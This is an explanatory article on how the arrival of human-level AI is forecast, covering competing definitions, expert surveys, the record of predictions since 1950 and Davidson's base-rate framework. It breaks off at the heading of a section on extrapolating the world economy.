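# How the arrival of human-level AI is forecast, and how the framing of the question changes the date

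## What is being forecast, and what it means to name no method

Forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of when machines will be able to do the work that people do. Computer scientists have made such estimates since the 1950s, and philosophers, economists, AI companies and professional forecasters now make them too. Some forecasters rely on their own judgement or on surveys of experts. Others extrapolate from the history of technology, the computing power of the brain or the measured abilities of current systems. Their answers range from "already here" to "never", partly because they are answering different questions.

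Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has polled researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the fourth round, run in December 2024. The pooled answers gave an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and of every occupation being automated by 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two questions seem to describe the same event, yet the dates are 56 years apart. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the results, the survey team does not know why, though differences in definition and in how the questions were asked may explain part of the gap.

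### The targets

The term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) is used for two different standards. The philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, coined it for a poll of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and defined it as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They wanted a new label because phrases such as "singularity" or "artificial general intelligence" would have associated the questionnaire with a particular camp. They also wanted a test of behaviour, so a neural network, a program of hand-written rules and a software copy of a human brain would all count if they could do the work. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that the definition is ambiguous, because "most professions" could mean most of the entries on a list of professions, or the professions that most working people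 hold.

AI Impacts uses the same name for a stricter standard. In their 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues said HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition requires machines to do every task rather than most, to outperform human workers rather than match a typical person, and to cost less. A machine that matched typical workers in nine professions out of ten would pass the Müller-Bostrom test and fail this one. So would a machine that outperformed everyone at everything but cost more to run than a worker's salary. The AI Impacts definition excludes only work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

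The second AI Impacts target is the full automation of labour (FAOL), the point when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues note that a world with HLMI should have already reached FAOL or be close to it. As defined, FAOL is no stricter than HLMI, so it is odd that respondents gave much later dates for it. AI Impacts asked some participants about HLMI and others about FAOL, so respondents did not have to reconcile the two.

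Secondary accounts often blur these definitions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give a useful overview of the field in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. However, they disclose that language models generated most of the prose, and the review misdescribes both targets. It attaches the Müller-Bostrom definition to the AI Impacts dates, and it treats FAOL as requiring economic deployment, although the original question included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

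Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed test. It roughly means a system with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks, and each forecaster fills in the details. The definition in OpenAI's charter, one of several that Sarma and colleagues collect, refers to most economically valuable work, which is close to Müller and Bostrom's standard. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 to compare machines with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, including memory and perception. On their scale, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. A more demanding version, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), has to match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. It requires more skill than Müller and Bostrom's standard but leaves out manual work, which the "every task" of AI Impacts includes. A machine that could not wire a house could therefore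 qualify as TED-AI but not as HLMI under the AI Impacts definition.

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus deal with the vagueness by writing resolution criteria, the conditions for judging whether a forecast event has occurred. But these criteria also narrow what is being forecast. Sarma and colleagues judge that Metaculus's criteria for AGI set a lower bar than many common definitions.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in 2016 by its consequences rather than its abilities, as AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Later forecasters have often put a number on this, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. A system well short of human level in most respects could in principle have such an effect, while one that met every test of ability could have no such effect if nobody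 used it. Whether transformative AI is a stricter or looser standard than HLMI therefore depends on how ability turns into social change.

### Capability, use and social change

Sarma and colleagues separate three events that people treat as one in casual talk about "AGI by 2035". A capability exists when a system first has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when people build the capability into widely used products and ways of working. Transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs or national security become measurable on a large scale.

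The intervals between these events can be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. Software spreads faster than electric motors (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so that interval is a poor guide to the length of the next one. But it shows that a technology can arrive decades before its broad economic effects, so a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

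HLMI and FAOL are both defined by what machines can do. Each requires machines to be cheaper than workers, but neither requires employers to buy them, so both could arrive while every worker still has a job. Capability questions can also be much narrower. One in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* concerns software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert expects an AI model to succeed at 80% of them by 2030. That date has no direct bearing on when machines will be able to do every task.

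People who work on AI risk often have other events in mind. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, lists several that are called "timelines", including the time until AI takes over AI research and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The choice of event affects the forecast even within one team. In late 2026 the members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all thought that an AI able to take over AI research would probably arrive in 2027, but their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

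### Where a method can enter a forecast

A technology-neutral forecast gives a date for machines reaching some level of ability by any method whatever. A method-tied forecast assumes a particular route, such as brain emulation or scaled-up neural networks, and dates the arrival by that route. The assumption can sit in the event, in the evidence or in a condition. Three invented sentences show the difference:

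- Event: "There is an even chance that by 2040 a trained neural network will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers."
- Evidence: "Machines will probably do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2040, because language models have been completing longer and longer tasks at a steady rate of improvement."
- Condition: "If current methods suffice, machines will probably do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2040."

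An event that can happen by any method is at least as likely by any given year as the same event restricted to one method. Every future in which a neural network reaches the bar by 2040 is also a future in which some machine has reached it by 2040. The 50% year, the year by which a forecaster gives the event an even chance, therefore cannot be later for "any method" than for neural networks. A forecaster who gives 2040 for neural networks and 2050 for "any method" has made a mistake.

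No such rule applies when the method appears only in the evidence. The definition of the event names no method, so a brain emulation would count, but the date comes from the record of one kind of system. That date can be too late, because another route might get there first, or too early, because the trend might stall below human level. The headline may mention only "AI", so it is often hard to tell from it how much the forecast depends on the method.

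A condition does something else again: it removes from view all the futures in which the condition fails. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that current methods suffice. If they do, she gives a 70% chance of arrival by 2040; if they do not, she gives 10%. Her overall chance of arrival by 2040 is

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34.

A forecaster can consistently say that human-level AI is likely to arrive by 2040 if current methods suffice, but unlikely to arrive by then overall. Anyone who quotes the first statement without its "if" misreports the year by which she gives arrival a 50% chance, placing it before 2040 instead of after.

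A forecast stays neutral about method if its conditions name no technology, though those conditions can still change the date. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and AI Impacts did the same in its HLMI question. The AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown in its dates.

A forecaster can expect human-level AI soon without assuming that current methods will produce it. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had written or contributed to papers on AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report. In the poll, AGI meant a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 66% of the researchers thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, while 52.4% thought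 that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 19 of the 103 must have held both views. The poll is small and is weak evidence about the field as a whole, but it shows that some researchers who give a near date are allowing for a method not yet known. A forecast that assumed current methods would leave out that possibility.

Even when a question names no method, a respondent may assume one, for example by reading "machines" and thinking only of language models.

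All of this differs from a framing effect, which is a change in the answers caused by wording or format alone while the event stays the same. Two wordings describe different events if some possible future would count as arrival under one but not the other. Replacing "machines" with "a trained neural network" changes what counts, so a different date may be reasonable. Asking for the probability by a given year, instead of the year for a given probability, leaves the event unchanged, yet when Grace and colleagues varied only this, the even-chance date for HLMI was 34 years away in one format and 17 in the other. The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates is harder to classify. It is a framing effect if respondents took the two for the same event, but the questions also had different preambles, and Grace and colleagues leave the matter open.

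### Reading a forecast spread over years

A careful forecaster gives a probability distribution over many possible years, and surveys usually record a few points on it. Müller and Bostrom asked each expert for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. A forecaster who gives these years sees one chance in ten that HLMI will exist by 2022, and one chance in ten that it will arrive after 2075 or never. The gap between the 50% and 90% years is about twice as long as the gap between the 10% and 50% years (35 years against 18). This is typical, because arrival cannot be earlier than today but can be very late.

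The 50% year alone hides most of this. Three invented forecasters illustrate the point:

| Forecaster | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year | Chance of "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2038 | 2045 | 2055 | 1% |
| Ben | 2030 | 2045 | 2150 | 5% |
| Carla | 2030 | 2045 | none | 25% |

A headline would give all three the same date, 2045. But Ben and Carla see a 10% chance of arrival by 2030, while Ana doesn't reach 10% until 2038. Ben also thinks it quite possible that human-level AI will not have arrived by the end of the century. Carla has no 90% year, because her probability never rises above 75%.

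Many real experts resemble Carla. Müller and Bostrom let respondents tick "never" instead of giving a year. Of the 170 who took part, 2 ticked it for the 10% mark, 7 for the 50% mark and 28, or 16.5%, for the 90% mark. A tick at the 90% mark means only that the respondent sees more than one chance in ten that HLMI will never exist. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages, which tends to make the published 90% year too early to represent the whole group's beliefs.

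Doubts about the machines themselves are a likelier reason for the ticks than war or collapse, because the question told respondents to assume that science would go on undisturbed. An older poll that Müller and Bostrom reprint also suggests this. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, where AI research began, 50 of 123 participants answered that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. On a separate question, 19 of 89 thought that people would never understand the basic operations of the brain well enough to simulate human thought. Somebody who believes that a thinking machine has to copy human thought, and that nobody will ever understand human thought well enough to copy it, has a consistent reason to say "never". But that reason depends on the method, and it has less force against a machine that does the same work in some other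 way.

Combining many forecasts into one date requires further choices. Müller and Bostrom used the median answer, which was 2040 for the 50% mark. The mean of the same answers was 2081, because respondents could enter any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers pulled the average up. AI Impacts instead fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each respondent's three pairs of year and probability, averages the curves, and finds the year in which the average passes 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. Because a gamma curve always climbs to 100% eventually, it can't represent a forecast like Carla's, and the fit has to turn her 25% chance of "never" into a chance of arrival at some very distant date.

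## The record of individual predictions since 1950

Early forecasters almost never gave a probability distribution. Their surviving predictions are mostly a sentence or two from a talk, report or magazine article, with a single date or a vague timeframe, and later writers have often repeated them without context. For Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of these predictions to their original sources and concluded that people commonly exaggerate how optimistic some of the most famous ones were.

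### From the imitation game to artificial general intelligence

The mathematician Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, and replaced it with a test of behaviour. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing (1950) predicted that in about fifty years, digital computers with a memory of about a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. This test is a much lower bar than HLMI, since a machine could fool three interrogators in ten for five minutes without being able to do anybody's job. The memory he specified was about six thousand times that of the Manchester computer of his day. He didn't tie the date to a particular way of programming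 the machine, though he ended the paper by suggesting that people might build a childlike machine and teach it.

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) set a general goal of building machines that could use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. Their loosely described method rested on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They gave no date for reaching the goal, but promised that ten men working for two months would make a "significant advance" on at least one of these problems.

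Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, said in 1957 that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. His most quoted prediction was that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Writers often date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. That doubt seems too strong. People can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines are also able to do, as long as the machines' lead is greater elsewhere. Simon was separating what would be technically possible from what would be economical, much as later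 forecasters separate capability from deployment. He predicted a general ability without naming a method, but he did not require the machines to be cheaper than workers.

The mathematician and cryptographer I.J. Good revised his forecast several times:

- In 1959 he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. The guess was conditional on success within a century, which he thought likely.
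- In 1962 he gave 1978, and sketched a route: build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, spend more to reach that of a human baby, then educate it.
- In 1965 he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, and thought it more likely than not before 2001.
- In 1970 he expected that machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

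His 1962 forecast specified both an ability and a rough method, whereas the 1965 definition mentions only an ability. Between 1962 and 1970 his central date moved 16 years later, although the event he was forecasting had also changed slightly.

Marvin Minsky, a co-author of the Dartmouth proposal, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Both predictions concern general ability and leave the method open. In *Life* magazine in 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach attributed a much bolder prediction of the same kind to Minsky, that there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with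 Darrach, said that many quotations in the article were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also got Turing's first name wrong, so the *Life* quotation is poor evidence of what Minsky believed.

By the mid-1970s most AI researchers had become wary of predicting when human-level AI would arrive. John McCarthy, who had organised the Dartmouth workshop, said in 1977 that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs that would take "five to 500 years".

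The excitement of the early 1980s centered on expert systems, programs that applied the rules of human specialists to a narrow problem. One of them, R1, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving it an estimated $40 million a year. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers using logic programming, in which a machine derives answers from stated facts and rules. The project's aim was vaguely general, but Muehlhauser judges that most of the enthusiasm of the time was for useful, narrow products. The collection of dated predictions he examined contains only three forecasts of anything like HLMI from 1971 to 1992. Two came from the roboticist Hans Moravec and one from the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three were based on comparisons of computing power with the brain, not on expert systems.

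General forecasts returned in the 1990s. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He listed several routes, including AI, closer links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain, so his prediction could come true without a machine that could think by itself. In the following decade the researchers Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg helped establish the term "artificial general intelligence", which specifies an ability but no method, to distinguish the field's original goal from the narrow programs that most of their colleagues were building.

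### What the forecasters took for granted

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five well-known cases in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They tried to recover the forecasters' unstated assumptions and judged each case by what people knew at the time.

The Dartmouth proposal did surprisingly well by that standard. The four proposers included the designer of a mass-produced computer and the founder of information theory. They had divided the problem into parts and knew that a machine could not just search through every possibility. Armstrong and colleagues think a reader in 1955 would have had good reason to trust them, and suggest several assumptions that could explain the proposers' confidence. The proposers may have assumed that intelligence resembled the problems they had already solved, and that tasks people find easy, such as understanding an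 English sentence, would be easy for machines too. They also seem to have believed that once they had captured part of a concept in a formal model, they could capture the rest. And since the IBM 701, a leading computer of the time, had only 73,728 bits of memory, they had to suppose that intelligence needs very little of the brain's processing.

In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet fully accomplished any of the tasks in the proposal. Machines have since become fluent in language, some six decades after the proposal. They did so by training on enormous amounts of text, without the precise description of language that the proposers had in mind.

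In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for RAND, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus described a recurring pattern of early success, lofty claims and unexpected difficulty. He argued that the programs of the day could not cope with ambiguity and context, and he was largely right, for largely the right reasons. But he also wrote that computers might be near the limit of what they could do, and that people would eventually have to consider non-digital machines. Armstrong and colleagues count this pessimism as overconfidence, because digital computers went on to win at chess and produce understandable translations. Muehlhauser is more forgiving, because Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the techniques of the 1960s. If so, his criticism of those techniques was sound, but his wording made it look like a limit on all digital machines.

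When Armstrong posted the paper online, a reader objected that Dreyfus was in it only because he had turned out partly right. Another replied that the Dartmouth proposal was famous and had been very wrong. Either way, a handful of famous cases cannot show how often outsiders do better than experts. They are more useful as examples of how a general claim can depend on an unstated assumption about method.

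The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who derived his dates from the growth of computing power, made many predictions for 2009 in a 1999 book. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and had nine volunteers assess them, allowing two extra years for them to come true. The volunteers made 531 assessments and rated 42% of them true or weakly true. That is respectable for detailed predictions ten years ahead, but well below the scores of 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147 in reviews that Kurzweil himself commissioned. The result supports his reading of trends in computer technology. It is much weaker evidence for his date for human-level AI, which also depends on the assumption that enough computing power will lead to it.

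### Ninety-five dated predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) treated individual predictions about AI as data. It drew on 257 predictions made since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected from the literature for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of these, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI.

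Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the year by which the forecaster gave AI a 50% chance of arriving or, failing that, the midpoint of the forecaster's range. If someone had predicted only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong admits that he had to use his judgement with phrases such as "within thirty years", which could mean a range or an end date. The set includes his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, which he no longer stood by in 2012.

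The predicted dates varied widely, and differences of fifty years were common. Even so, 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years after the time of writing. This was true of 21 of the 62 predictions by people Armstrong and Sotala classed as experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 by non-experts (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when human-level AI would arrive, and that recent forecasts probably shared the faults of the failed ones.

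Armstrong and Sotala had a theoretical reason to expect this. People develop good judgement when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody who predicts human-level AI gets such feedback. They also distinguished between "grind", progress that comes from steady work and money, and "insight", progress that needs a new idea. Grind is fairly predictable but insight is not, which is why mathematicians seldom say when somebody will solve a famous open problem. Anyone who derives the date from computing power assumes that only grind remains, and Armstrong and Sotala found that many forecasters never argued for that assumption.

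The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public spreadsheet does not record who was an expert. Its "expert authority" column marks predictions that rest on an expert's unexplained judgement, and 62 entries carry that mark. A researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert. Five people, including Good and Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that they made the error, but their 2014 paper with ÓhÉigeartaigh, published before anyone noticed the error, repeats the finding.

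Armstrong then compared four groups that AI Impacts had formed from the predictors' apparent fields of work:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, with only 13 AGI researchers, but their predictions differ. People usually work on AGI because they think it is achievable, so their earlier dates may reflect who enters the field as much as what they learn there. The table does not show which group is more accurate.

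### What the re-analysis left standing

The figures in the table come from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the data. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results that had been counted as one person's prediction, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that were not about general AI. It also added some missing predictions, bringing the final total to 65. It replaced Armstrong's single year with two: the latest year by which a statement implied that AI was still unlikely, and the earliest by which it implied that AI was likely. The median of the second was 2037, compared with 2030 for Armstrong's measure.

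The sample was still unrepresentative after the data were cleaned. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions came from three sources: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who had met through mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews by one man, Alexander Kruel, in 2011 and 2012. Most of those interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website created by MIRI. People in other circles might have collected predictions with quite different dates.

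The collection also leaves out sceptics who gave no date. Claude Shannon, an information theorist and one of the Dartmouth proposers, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. In 1961 he had suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer. John Pierce of Bell Labs, after hearing Minsky's hopes for the machines of 1961, asked how long he would have to wait. Most researchers published nothing about timing. In a 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists, most expected human-level machines to be more than 20 years away.

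AI Impacts tested for this bias by comparing public statements with the survey answers of similar people. The survey dates were later in about half of the comparisons and roughly the same in the rest. AI Impacts estimates the overall difference at about a decade, as one would expect if people with surprising views are more eager to publish them. However, the matching was rough, and Kruel's interviews were counted as both public statements and survey answers.

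By 2012, the dates of only 15 of the original 95 predictions had passed. All 15 had failed, but any prediction that came due before human-level AI existed was bound to fail, and the others could not yet be scored. All 15 also concerned the same event, so they are closer to one observation than to 15 independent ones. Their resemblance to later predictions doesn't prove much either, because "in about twenty years" could be wrong in 1965 and right in 2010. Forecasts made around 2010 from within the cluster come due between about 2026 and 2035. Many old forecasts are also hard to score because of their wording. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that long-range forecasters in general often stated their predictions too imprecisely to be judged.

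These objections weaken the popular claim that human-level AI is "always twenty years away". About two thirds of the original predictions fell outside the 16-to-25-year window. In the cleaned data, the same share as fell inside that window, 36%, is spread over a wider one of 10 to 25 years, so the predictions cluster less tightly than they first appeared to. The related idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death has even less support. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, and AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and predicted distance.

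The record gives the saying some support, though. AI Impacts found that people writing before and after 2000 placed human-level AI at similar distances from their own time, so the predicted date moved later as the years passed. This evidence is limited because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another. However, all six predictions from before 1980 were below the median distance of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. The record therefore best supports the claim of overoptimism for the few founders of the field who published dates, and provides little evidence about whether later forecasters are also overoptimistic.

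A date that keeps receding is not necessarily a sign of bad reasoning. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 3.4% chance of arriving in any year in which it does not already exist. Her chance of seeing no arrival in 20 years is

0.966²⁰ ≈ 0.50,

so her 50% year is 20 years away. If nothing arrives in the next decade and she keeps the same yearly chance, it will still be 20 years away. Her mistake, if she makes one, is to learn nothing from the wait. Had 3.4% been right from 1956 onwards, the chance of reaching 2012 without human-level AI would have been 0.966⁵⁶, or about 14%. Those 56 years are therefore some evidence that the yearly chance was lower than that, at least for most of the period, but they do not rule it out.

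## Forecasts from base rates, long-run trends and market prices

Most early forecasters had a view about how AI worked and what it still lacked. A forecast can also be made without such a view, much as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing how each fire will start. This kind of forecast uses evidence from outside AI research: how long other ambitious technologies took, how the world economy has grown, or what return investors demand on thirty-year loans.

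### A function and the ways to deliver it

The idea behind such forecasts comes from the technology forecasters of the 1960s and 1970s. Joseph Martino, who wrote one of their standard textbooks, distinguished a function, which is what a technology does for its users, from the technical approaches that perform it. For example, propeller aircraft and jets are two approaches to flying passengers across an ocean. A single approach usually improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its physical limits. The function can keep improving, because a new approach takes over when the old one levels off. The physicist Robert Ayres used the term "envelope curve" for the line along the tops of all the approaches' curves when they are plotted on one chart. A forecaster who extends that line assumes that another approach will appear, but doesn't have to say which.

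Computing is a good example of a long-run trend that continued as the technology changed. Computers have used electromechanical relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimates that the price of computation fell by a factor of 100 billion between 1956 and 2020, which is a halving about every 21 months. An engineer in 1956 who considered only how cheap vacuum tubes could become would have failed to predict almost all of this fall. Davidson assumed a further hundredfold fall by 2036, which is a halving every 29 months, so his projection allows for some slowing.

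An envelope breaks when no new approach arrives in time, when the function meets a physical limit, or when people stop paying for more of it. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) gives aeronautics as a possible case. The field progressed much less in the half-century after the first moon landing and the first commercial flights of the Boeing 747 than in the half-century before. The main obstacle to faster airliners was cost rather than physics, since Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound until 2003.

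Forecasters can't draw such a curve for human-level AI because there is no continuous record of machine intelligence on a single scale going back to the 1950s. Computing power has a long record, but it is an input to AI rather than a measure of intelligence. To get a date from it, a forecaster has to estimate how much computing power a human-level machine needs, which usually means assuming a method for building one. Davidson accepts that extrapolation is the better tool in fields with a steady measure of progress, such as the number of transistors on a chip. He designed his own framework for fields without such a measure.

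### Counting the failures so far

Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort was going into AI and whether AGI existed yet. He then asks what that person should believe about the coming decades.

One approach uses the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the question of how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. Applied to AGI, the rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes at the start that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). With 64 failures between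 1956 and 2020, the rule gives AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. But the same rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten. The result also depends on the arbitrary choice of trial length. If each trial is a month, the Dartmouth researchers' chance of success within ten years rises to 99%.

Davidson keeps the trials but changes the starting point. The forecaster picks a first-trial probability, f, which is the chance of success in the first year of serious effort, and a date from which to start counting. She then treats f as though it came from an imaginary track record of one success (the "virtual success") and 1/f − 1 failures. If f is 1/100, the imaginary record contains 99 failures, and each real year without AGI adds another. After n real failures, the chance of success in the next m trials is

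m / (1/f − 1 + n + m).

By 2026, 70 years had passed since the Dartmouth workshop. For the 14 years to 2040, f = 1/100 gives

14 / (99 + 70 + 14) ≈ 7.7%.

With f = 1/300, the first number in the denominator becomes 299 and the probability is 3.7%. If the count starts in 2012, there are only 14 failures, and f = 1/100 gives 14/127, or about 11%.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2040, counting from 1956 | Chance of AGI by 2040, counting from 2012 |
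|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 10.5% | 18.2% |
| 1/100 | 7.7% | 11.0% |
| 1/300 | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| 1/1000 | 1.3% | 1.4% |

The choice of start date can implicitly introduce another forecasting method. People usually choose 2012 because a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest that year and set off the current wave of AI. That choice assumes that earlier decades were not serious attempts. Davidson's own late date is 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. He also tried 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always wanted to automate their work. If every year since then is a full trial, the chance of AGI by 2036 is only about 0.2%. Because technology advanced very slowly in ancient times, Davidson also weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress. The whole period before 1956 was then worth between 139 and 220 trials,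 and f = 1/300 gave about a 3% chance.

When f is small, the failures so far make little difference. With f = 1/300, seventy failures lower the chance of success in a 14-year period from 4.5% to 3.7%. Davidson uses this against the common argument that AGI can't be near because people have been trying for so long. The failures alone can't produce a very low probability, so a forecaster who gives one must have thought from the outset that AGI would take many centuries.

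The years without AGI have a much larger effect on the 50% year. With f = 1/100, a forecaster in 1956 would have put it at 2055. By 2026 she would put it at 2195, because each year without AGI moves it two years later. If she had kept the same yearly chance throughout, each of those years would have moved it only one year later.

The result depends mostly on f, and Davidson calls his arguments for its value fairly weak. He drew on four kinds of comparison:

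- Scientific fields have often achieved ambitious aims. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Allowing for the failures missing from such a list, he gets 1/300 as a conservative estimate and 1/50 as an optimistic one.
- In 2020, scientists were trying to build several other technologies that could transform society. If f were above 1/100, the same method would predict an implausible number of them within a decade.
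- Very few inventions have transformed work and society as AGI might. If history contains two, f should be below 1/130.
- AI Impacts found that an unsolved mathematical conjecture of some note has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year.

From these he settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle, and said that others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

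Far more people work on AI now than in 1956, so a calendar year is a crude unit for counting trials. Davidson tried counting each 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI as a trial instead. He estimated from published papers that this total was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole. At those rates, a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field. If each year of AI research counts as two and a half typical years, the chance of AGI by 2036 with f = 1/300 rises from 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or about 4%, to 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or about 8%.

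He then did the same for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Here a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute used to train any one system. He used progress in image recognition to convert between research and compute. He also had to guess the cost of the largest training run of 2036, which might be $100 million or $100 billion. His central estimate rises to about 15%, partly because he gives half the weight to late start dates. This version is also the least neutral about method, since it assumes that larger training runs drive progress, which suits neural networks better than programs of hand-written rules.

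Davidson's overall estimate starts with 30% of the weight on each type of trial and 10% on AGI being impossible. It then shifts weight away from the versions that made success before 2020 most likely. The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. His low and high estimates for 2036 are 1% and 18%.

One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a 2022 explainer from the research group Epoch AI, called the framework useless because AI research has no clear-cut "first trial". Davidson's defence is that the trials need not be real, because what matters is how the probability is spread over the total time to AGI. A forecaster can choose f by asking how likely success was within, say, the first 50 years. Davidson also tested a model in which AGI requires several steps in sequence. It gave much lower chances than the original model in the early years,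 but after a few decades the two agreed to within a factor of two. The results converge because the calculation does not include how many steps remain, so as far as the forecaster knows, there may be only one.

The framework's greatest weakness, as Davidson acknowledges, is that it leaves out all evidence about how close researchers are to AGI and how quickly they are getting closer, which some people consider the best evidence available. He calculated that if 2025 ended without AGI, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 would drop from 8% to 4.6%, partly because fewer years would remain. The calculation ignores progress such as GPT-5 scoring about twice as high as GPT-4 on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, and would have been the same if AI had not improved at all.

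### Extrapolating the world economy

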